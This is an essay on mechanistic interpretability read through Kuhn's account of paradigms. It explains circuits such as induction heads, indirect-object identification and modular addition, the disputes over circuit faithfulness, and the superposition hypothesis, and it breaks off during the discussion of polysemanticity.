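# Mechanistic interpretability as a candidate paradigm, and its crisis over sparse autoencoders

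## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm, and what interpretability researchers study

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks work by studying their internal parts. Engineers design the training process that adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs are good, but they do not write the rules the network follows, and they rarely understand the mechanisms that result. Under the practical standard set in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), understanding these mechanisms should let someone predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

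Between 2022 and 2024 the field acquired a common method. Researchers train a second, small network, most often a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a large model's internal numbers from a few entries in a big dictionary, and they hope that each entry will match one thing a person could name. At the start of 2025 Sharkey and colleagues ranked the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders as the most popular of its kind and described eight limitations of it. Results on practical tasks then disappointed many users, and researchers disagreed about what this meant. One long-standing opinion is that interpretability is *preparadigmatic*, too young to have settled on its problems and methods. On that view, a popular tool has failed and little else has changed. Sharkey (2025) replied in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field does have a paradigm and that its current phase is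 in crisis. Other researchers kept repairing and applying the method, treating it as sound but flawed. The vocabulary of paradigms and crises comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

### Kuhn's account of how a science develops

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued against the view that science steadily accumulates truths. He called a piece of work a paradigm if it was striking enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. He used the term *normal science* for research that builds on a paradigm without questioning it.

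Scientists can work in a field before it has a paradigm. Before Newton's *Opticks*, several schools explained light in incompatible ways, and each treated the phenomena it explained best as its central evidence. Authors could not assume a common body of belief, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote to address rival schools as much as to describe nature. People made real discoveries in such periods, but collective progress was harder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, because so much effort went into arguments over fundamentals.

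Kuhn's fullest example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, nearly every leading experimenter had his own view of what it was. Some thought attraction and the generation of charge by friction were basic; they explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce and put off the study of conduction. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. This group had the idea of bottling the fluid. In the early 1740s at least two investigators independently developed the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge, and Benjamin Franklin set out to explain it. His success in doing so did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory, although it never quite accounted for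 the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

Over the next decades, electricians stopped restating first principles and built special equipment for narrow questions. Earlier workers had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no consistent pattern. Coulomb started from the theory that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. He built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges and obtained a law. Electricians also began reporting their work in articles for one another instead of books for curious readers. The Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see his school almost disappear. A community can evidently share a paradigm while disputing the nature of what it studies, as electricians did after Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that there were two electric fluids instead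 of one. They disagreed about it for years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps went on using Franklin's results.

Kuhn compared normal science to solving puzzles, by which he meant problems that have an assured solution and rules limiting what counts as one. A jigsaw made of pieces from two different boxes is not a puzzle in this sense, and curing cancer often isn't, because they may have no solution. In normal science, the paradigm gives researchers confidence that a solution exists, so when one of them doesn't get the expected result, colleagues think less of the researcher, not the theory. One way to tell whether a group is doing normal science is to see whether its members blame the researcher or the theory when an experiment fails.

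An *anomaly* is a result that the paradigm gave researchers no reason to expect and that they can't readily explain with their usual methods. Scientists can live with anomalies for a long time. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, his theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. The orbit of Mercury also departed from Newtonian predictions. In that case Newton's theory did eventually give way to Einstein's general relativity, but Mercury had played no part in the crisis that came before. So an unexplained result, even a famous one, is weak evidence that a paradigm is in trouble.

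A *crisis* begins when practitioners lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its anomalies and start to debate the fundamentals openly. Kuhn described three ways it can end. The old methods may solve the problem after all, the community may leave it to a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate for paradigm may appear and set off a battle over its acceptance. He thought scientists never drop a paradigm without replacing it, because the judgment that leads them to reject one always includes a comparison with a rival. It is less clear whether a simple technique that outperforms an elaborate one counts as such a rival, since a better tool doesn't have to come with a theory.

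### Two senses of one word

Critics complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" too loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, found at least twenty-two uses of it. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two.

In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything shared by the members of a scientific community that explains why they communicate so easily and reach such similar judgments. Kuhn renamed this the *disciplinary matrix* and described four kinds of element in it. *Symbolic generalizations* are formulas or sentences that members use without dispute, such as Newton's second law, f = ma. *Models* are shared pictures of what the world consists of, or at least resembles, such as the picture of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. *Values* are the qualities that members look for in good work, such as accurate prediction, simplicity and consistency. *Exemplars* are concrete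 solved problems, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum, that students work through and researchers later imitate.

Members need not hold all of these with equal conviction. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all worked with combining weights, which Dalton's atomic theory had brought into general use, but some of them denied that atoms existed. Members who share a value can also apply it differently. Einstein and Bohr both valued consistency, but Einstein found the inconsistencies of the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected normal science to resolve them. Kuhn thought such differences useful because they spread risk across a community.

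The narrow sense of "paradigm" is the exemplar alone, and Kuhn considered it the deeper of the two. He starts with students who read a chapter, believe they understand it, and then cannot do the problems at the end, because the law by itself does not show them how to apply it. For a falling body, f = ma becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²); for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²); for a gyroscope the resemblance is hard to see. Students learn from worked problems to see a new situation as like an old one. Researchers do the same. Galileo treated a ball that rolls down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens analyzed a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's ideal ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the flow as a Huygens pendulum.

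In the postscript, Kuhn also revised his view of immature sciences, which affects how "preparadigmatic" should be used. He now held that their competing schools have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. A mature field's paradigm identifies puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. Shared ideas alone therefore don't show that a field is mature. The word "paradigm" is most useful here in the broad sense, for the model solutions, theory, methods and standards that a research community shares and works from, with "exemplar" for the narrow sense. A preparadigmatic field is one whose schools have not yet agreed on problems, methods or standards. A small field can still have a paradigm, since Kuhn thought a typical scientific community might have about a hundred members and that a revolution could take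 place among fewer than twenty-five.

### Four questions for a young field

A scientist who learns a paradigm, Kuhn wrote, acquires theory, methods and standards together. His account therefore suggests four questions to ask about interpretability.

1. Are there exemplars that others copy? Admiration is not enough. By the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to attack them, and serves as the measure of a good solution. A famous result that nobody has used as a template does none of this.
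2. Is there a theory that researchers take for granted? They need not believe it literally, as the chemists' disagreement over atoms shows, but they build on it without stopping to defend it.
3. Do researchers agree on what counts as success? Kuhn's illustration is a physicist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light. He must show from optical theory that the numbers it produces really are wavelengths. If he cannot, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing.
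4. Does a training pass these things on? Here Kuhn added a qualification. In the natural sciences, specialist journals, societies and courses have usually arrived with a field's first paradigm, but he excepted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. Concern about the safety of AI systems is such a need, so the existence of courses in interpretability would not by itself show that it has a paradigm.

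All four questions apply to the community as a whole. Around 1740 the fluid theorists had a productive idea that guided their choice of experiments, but electricity researchers were still divided into competing schools.

### The parts of a network and how researchers test them

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are *transformers*, the design behind modern language models. One example is enough to explain all the basic terms. Given the text "The capital of France is", a language model should continue with "Paris".

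A *neuron* is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The multipliers are called *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. A *layer* is a set of neurons that operate at the same stage of the calculation. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input form an *activation vector*, which changes when, for example, "Italy" replaces "France" in the prompt.

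A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the *residual stream*, as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so information persists there unless a later layer cancels it. An *attention head* copies information from one token's stream to another's. In "The capital of France is", for instance, it might copy information from "France" to "is", where the model must answer. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layer is a block of neurons that operates on each token's stream separately, and it might add the link between France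 and Paris. Finally, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" has the highest score.

To find out which of these parts matter, researchers interfere with them. *Ablation* means deleting a component's activations, often by setting them to zero. If the model no longer produces "Paris" without a certain head, that head probably contributes. *Activation patching* means replacing an activation with one from a different run. The standard procedure, as in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", and then runs the Italy prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one from the France run. A common measure is the logit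 of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is how much this difference increases from the plain Italy run to the patched run.

The direction of the patch affects what a researcher may conclude. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the version just described *denoising*, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. *Noising* puts an Italy activation into the France run and tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry "France" forward to the end of the sentence, restoring either might bring back "Paris", while corrupting only one might change very little. The choice of prompts also matters. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so patching between them cannot reveal which components make the answer a city, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Results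 also depend on the measure, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Two careful teams could therefore study the same model and rank its parts differently, which is a problem for any field that wants agreed standards.

Two other tools work with directions in the space of activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations from labeled examples, such as prompts that are or aren't about France. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change the model's behavior. For example, adding a suitable "France" direction might make the model answer the Italy prompt with "Paris".

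A researcher using a probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the network. A researcher doing reverse engineering instead divides the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it, returning to an earlier step if it fails. The researcher must therefore decide what the parts are. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the obvious candidates, the neurons, attention heads and layers that designers put there, so the choice of parts depends on the theory the researcher starts from.

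## Circuits as shared model solutions

One influential answer to the question of what a network's parts are came from a team at OpenAI that studied image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative:

1. *Features* are the basic units of a network. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction among a layer's activations. Often that direction is a single neuron.
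2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, and researchers can read meaningful algorithms off those weights.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this *universality*.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In* the parts are features, but later studies of language models mostly used coarser parts, such as whole attention heads.

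Olah and colleagues thought Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields fitted interpretability well. They hoped circuits could provide a foundation for the field, because a claim about a small circuit can be shown to be false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

Their leading example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations. As the team rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. The weights were consistent with this behavior. Each detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights from an earlier curve detector with the same orientation are arranged in a curve, and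 detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The team then set the weights by hand to match this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They also found curve detectors in three other image networks, though they described their evidence for universality as anecdotal.

### Induction heads

Image networks like InceptionV1 have no attention heads, so language models needed a new kind of analysis. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had only one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They divided the work of each head into two calculations. The *QK circuit* (for query and key) determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The *OV circuit* (for output and value) determines what the head does with the information from those tokens.

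Let x be the residual-stream vector of the current token and y that of an earlier one. The head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For each token it attends to, the head then adds W_O W_V y, multiplied by that token's weight, to the current token's stream. The two pairs of matrices do different jobs, so researchers can study them separately.

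A one-layer model can only do simple things with this machinery. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely. The analysis still explains some odd behavior. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

A model with two layers can continue a pattern it has seen only once. Given "A B … A", it predicts "B". For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the model predicts "Lovelace" (assuming each word is one token).

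1. At "Lovelace", a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends one position back. It writes information about "Ada" into the stream of "Lovelace".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer forms a query that represents the current token, "Ada".
3. The same head forms a key at each earlier position, using what the previous-token head wrote there. The key at "Lovelace" therefore represents "Ada". It matches the query and receives a high score.
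4. The head attends to "Lovelace", and its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The model predicts "Lovelace".

Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an *induction head*. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

They tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended where the account predicted. They also checked the weights. If a head matches and copies tokens, its QK and OV matrices should both tend to map each token to itself, which gives them mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. This test was not circular, because the team had picked out the heads by the strength of their connection to the previous-token head, which implies nothing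 about the sign of the eigenvalues.

### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) solved the next case in GPT-2 small, a model that had not been simplified for study and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

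Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three names, none repeated. They found three main groups of heads. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* pick up this signal and steer the *name mover heads* away from "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

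The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two are induction heads, which here help mark where the repeated name first appeared instead of predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues recognized them because they knew the earlier solution, much as Huygens recognized Galileo's pendulum inside a more complicated one.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. In the full model, the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 3.56 on average, and the circuit alone recovered 87% of this difference, a property the paper calls *faithfulness*. The paper also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did so when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of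 heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original 3.56.

The circuit did yield a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

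When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same behavior in whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then measured it head by head in Pythia-1B, a research model, and found that the model compensates for the loss of many later-layer heads, though imperfectly. This self-repair is a problem for ablation as a method, because it can make an important head look unimportant. To work around it, Wang and colleagues repeated their search after the knockout and found eight *backup name mover heads*.

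### Modular addition

Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

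Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For inputs a and b, it does the following.

1. It represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way, where w = 2πk/113. This network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two rotations. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
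3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up the results for all five frequencies. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When the team deleted everything in the logits except the five frequencies, the network's error fell by 70%. When they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. No circuit in a language model has evidence this complete. The analysis also explained grokking. The rotation circuit formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterward, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized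 solution.

Modular addition gave researchers a way to test universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from addition to other mathematical groups. Other researchers found that changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all these circuits implement a single abstract algorithm. If that is right, models share the algorithm but not the particular parts that carry it out, which is a weaker form of universality than Olah and colleagues suggested.

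### Whether later researchers copied these solutions

These three cases do well as exemplars, judged by how often others have imitated them. The method is to choose a narrow behavior, locate the responsible parts of the model by patching, and check them by ablation. Some of this predates Wang and colleagues, since Vig and colleagues used similar methods in 2020 to trace gender bias through a language model. Several studies followed the same plan in 2023. Heimersheim and Janiak found a circuit that completes Python documentation, Hanna and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small that picks a year later than a given one, and Nanda and colleagues examined how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

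In 2023 Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, and colleagues automated the search for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests a model's internal connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Developers of later, faster methods often test them on circuits that are already known. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, first tests whether its method can reproduce circuits from earlier work, such as the one for indirect objects. That circuit is now so standard that GPT-5 could outline it on request in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although it credited Anthropic with work that Redwood Research had led.

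Later papers build on the modular addition work. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) examines why training comes to favor the rotation circuit over memorization. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same Fourier analysis to networks that generate images and finds that they use the same trigonometric identities.

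### Disagreement over what counts as a good circuit

An exemplar should also set the standard for judging solutions, and here the record is weaker. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven studies that used patching and found that no two used quite the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, its median faithfulness score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, lowered the score. Even with the same method, scores varied widely between sentences.

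Miller and colleagues showed why this happens using a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so that its correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys information the model needs, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the kind of ablation. When the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search, three automated methods recovered it perfectly.

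Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation helps define the task a circuit is tested on. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the model needs to name Mary, including the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation lets the circuit leave those components out. This is a reasonable defense of circuit research, but it means that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the method is reported with it. The choice of faithfulness threshold matters too. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one needed circuits of equal size to reach 85% faithfulness on the indirect-object task, but the normal model needed a much larger one to get close to 100%.

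A circuit can also score highly while leaving some of the model's behavior unexplained. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the indirect-object circuit on 26,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of its correct answers but reproduced only 14% of its errors. It gave the right name on the rest, so it was a better account of the task than of the model. Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 of the omitted combinations of head and token position. The larger circuit reproduced 75% of the errors and lost only 0.4 percentage points of agreement on the correct answers. The object in the sentence was partly responsible for the errors. Replacing information about a word such as "bone" with information about "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The field's usual methods thus solved much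 of a well-defined puzzle left by an earlier circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect-object task, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet both scored 100%. Chen and colleagues still regard such circuits as meaningful, but as one valid mechanism among many, and they argue that researchers should stop speaking of *the* circuit for a task. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including most of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. This leaves room for doubt about how much the model uses each circuit, since a subnetwork that can do a task alone may contribute little when the rest of the network is running.

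Critics also object that the tasks are narrow. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variations of the sentences used to find them. One circuit found using two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. However, the circuit found using three-person sentences scored −0.85 on three-person sentences, so the automated search failed there even without a change of task. Wang and colleagues defended narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms in biology, which biologists study to learn lessons that apply beyond one species.

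*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the recipe to three models with three to four billion parameters, around thirty times as many as GPT-2 small. In one task, the prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. About twenty heads write each example's class into the stream of its label. About ninety later heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. All three models use the same kinds of parts, though different heads fill the roles.

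The earlier solution carried over but became less simple. Knocking out six named heads of the first kind did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers, because the work is spread across many heads. The account also covers only a choice between two labels, and these models are still small by 2026 standards.

Attention heads were also the easier part of the network to explain. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues said they had made much less progress on them. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers unchanged, although GPT-2 small could not do the task without them. These layers are hard to explain because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed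 out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so nobody can read an algorithm directly from it.

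## Superposition as the shared theory

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features to store than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent several features. Olah and colleagues developed this idea into the *superposition hypothesis* in 2020, though *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to work on word embeddings from 2016 and 2018. Most attempts to break activations into features have since relied on it, which makes it the best candidate for a theory that interpretability researchers share. It is easy to confuse with two related ideas, and the evidence for each is different.

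- *Polysemantic neurons* are an observation. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.
- The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features as directions among their activations. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a direction.
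- *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. "Cat" adds 1 to both neurons, while "car" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so anyone who knew them could read off each feature without error. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in the residual stream.

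The geometry of large spaces makes superposition plausible. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that a model could store and read back exponentially many features if only a few were active at a time. These features would interfere with one another, because each active feature looks like a slight activation of the others.

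### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that trained networks really do this. They used made-up data so that they would know what the features were. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, by computing h = Wx. It then tries to rebuild the list:

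x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. The dot product of W_i and W_j determines how much feature j leaks into the reading for feature i, and the bias b shifts every reading up or down. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's *importance*, I_i.

Without the ReLU, the network gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. For five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the team found the following:

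- When every feature is always active, the two most important ones get a dimension each, and the network drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the network stores the four most important features as two pairs. The members of a pair point in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stores all five as a pentagon.

The loss shows why the ReLU matters. When a single feature is active with a value of 1, the expected error is proportional to

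Σ I_i(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to read the active feature, and the second is the loss from false signals in the other features. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the overlap adds no loss. This is why opposite pairs appear first. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too.

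How a network stores features also depends on their importance. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity of both and the importance of the second. When the features were dense, the network generally represented only the more important one. When they were sparse enough, it represented both, in opposite directions along the dimension. The change between solutions was abrupt, like a phase change in physics. In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedrons and pentagons. The team suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

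Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, and their comments appeared with the paper. Redwood's group also found that the boundaries between phases depended heavily on the choice of nonlinear function.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart, and the bias is −0.309. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighboring directions and cos 144° = −0.809 for directions two steps apart.

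If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbors, features 2 and 5, read 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. Features 3 and 4 get a negative sum, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output therefore identifies the right feature with no false signals, but the reading is too low. Trained networks correct this by using longer feature vectors. Here a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447 would bring the reading to 1.

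When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes zero, so the network represents neither feature as active. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.309.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
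| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of this tradeoff depends on how often features are active together. If each one is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77% of inputs contain no feature, 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain two or more. The pentagon therefore identifies the active features correctly on nearly all inputs, whereas a network that gave its two dimensions to two features would always miss the other three. If each feature is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain at least two, and the pentagon often fails. In general, if features become ten times rarer, each is ten times less useful to store, but a collision between any two is a hundred times less likely.

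The last row of the table shows that neighbors can be active together without harm. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks place features that tend to occur together at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. The networks tend to place features that never occur together opposite each other.

### The puzzle the theory set

If superposition is real, a language model's features exist as directions in its activations, but nobody knows which directions, and finding them became the field's main problem. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features for safety reasons, since it would bring researchers much closer to showing that a model has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. They considered training models without superposition, which is easy in toy models but raises the loss. They expected a large increase in a real language model because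 so many of its features are rare. The main alternative was to train the model as usual and search for the directions afterward.

That search looked like a problem neuroscientists had already solved. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field modeled the visual cortex with *sparse coding*. Their algorithm learned a dictionary of small image patterns from photographs, chosen so that a few of them could rebuild any patch. The patterns resembled the edges and bars that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The same procedure might find a model's features if it were applied to activation vectors instead of photographs. A branch of mathematics called compressed sensing was also encouraging, because it shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

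*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites this history, from toy model to sparse autoencoder, as an example of a theoretical idea leading to a practical tool. The history also fits Kuhn's description of a mature paradigm, because the theory gave researchers a reason to expect a solution, though only if the hypothesis was right. Elhage and colleagues also warned of practical obstacles, since nobody knew how many features to look for and the search might involve data on millions of neurons over billions of tokens.

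### Whether real language models use superposition

The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built both conditions into their data. They had reasons to think real data are similar (most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example), but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best check was to compare the toy model's predictions with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons. The toy model predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 does have more in its later layers, which detect rarer things. This is modest support, because researchers had proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, and there are other explanations.

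Chance is one cause of polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. A network's weights are random before training, so two features may start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a post about the same effect, estimates the number of these collisions. With n features and m neurons, any two features collide with probability 1/m, so there should be about n²/2m collisions. A network with 100 features and 1,000 neurons would start with about five.

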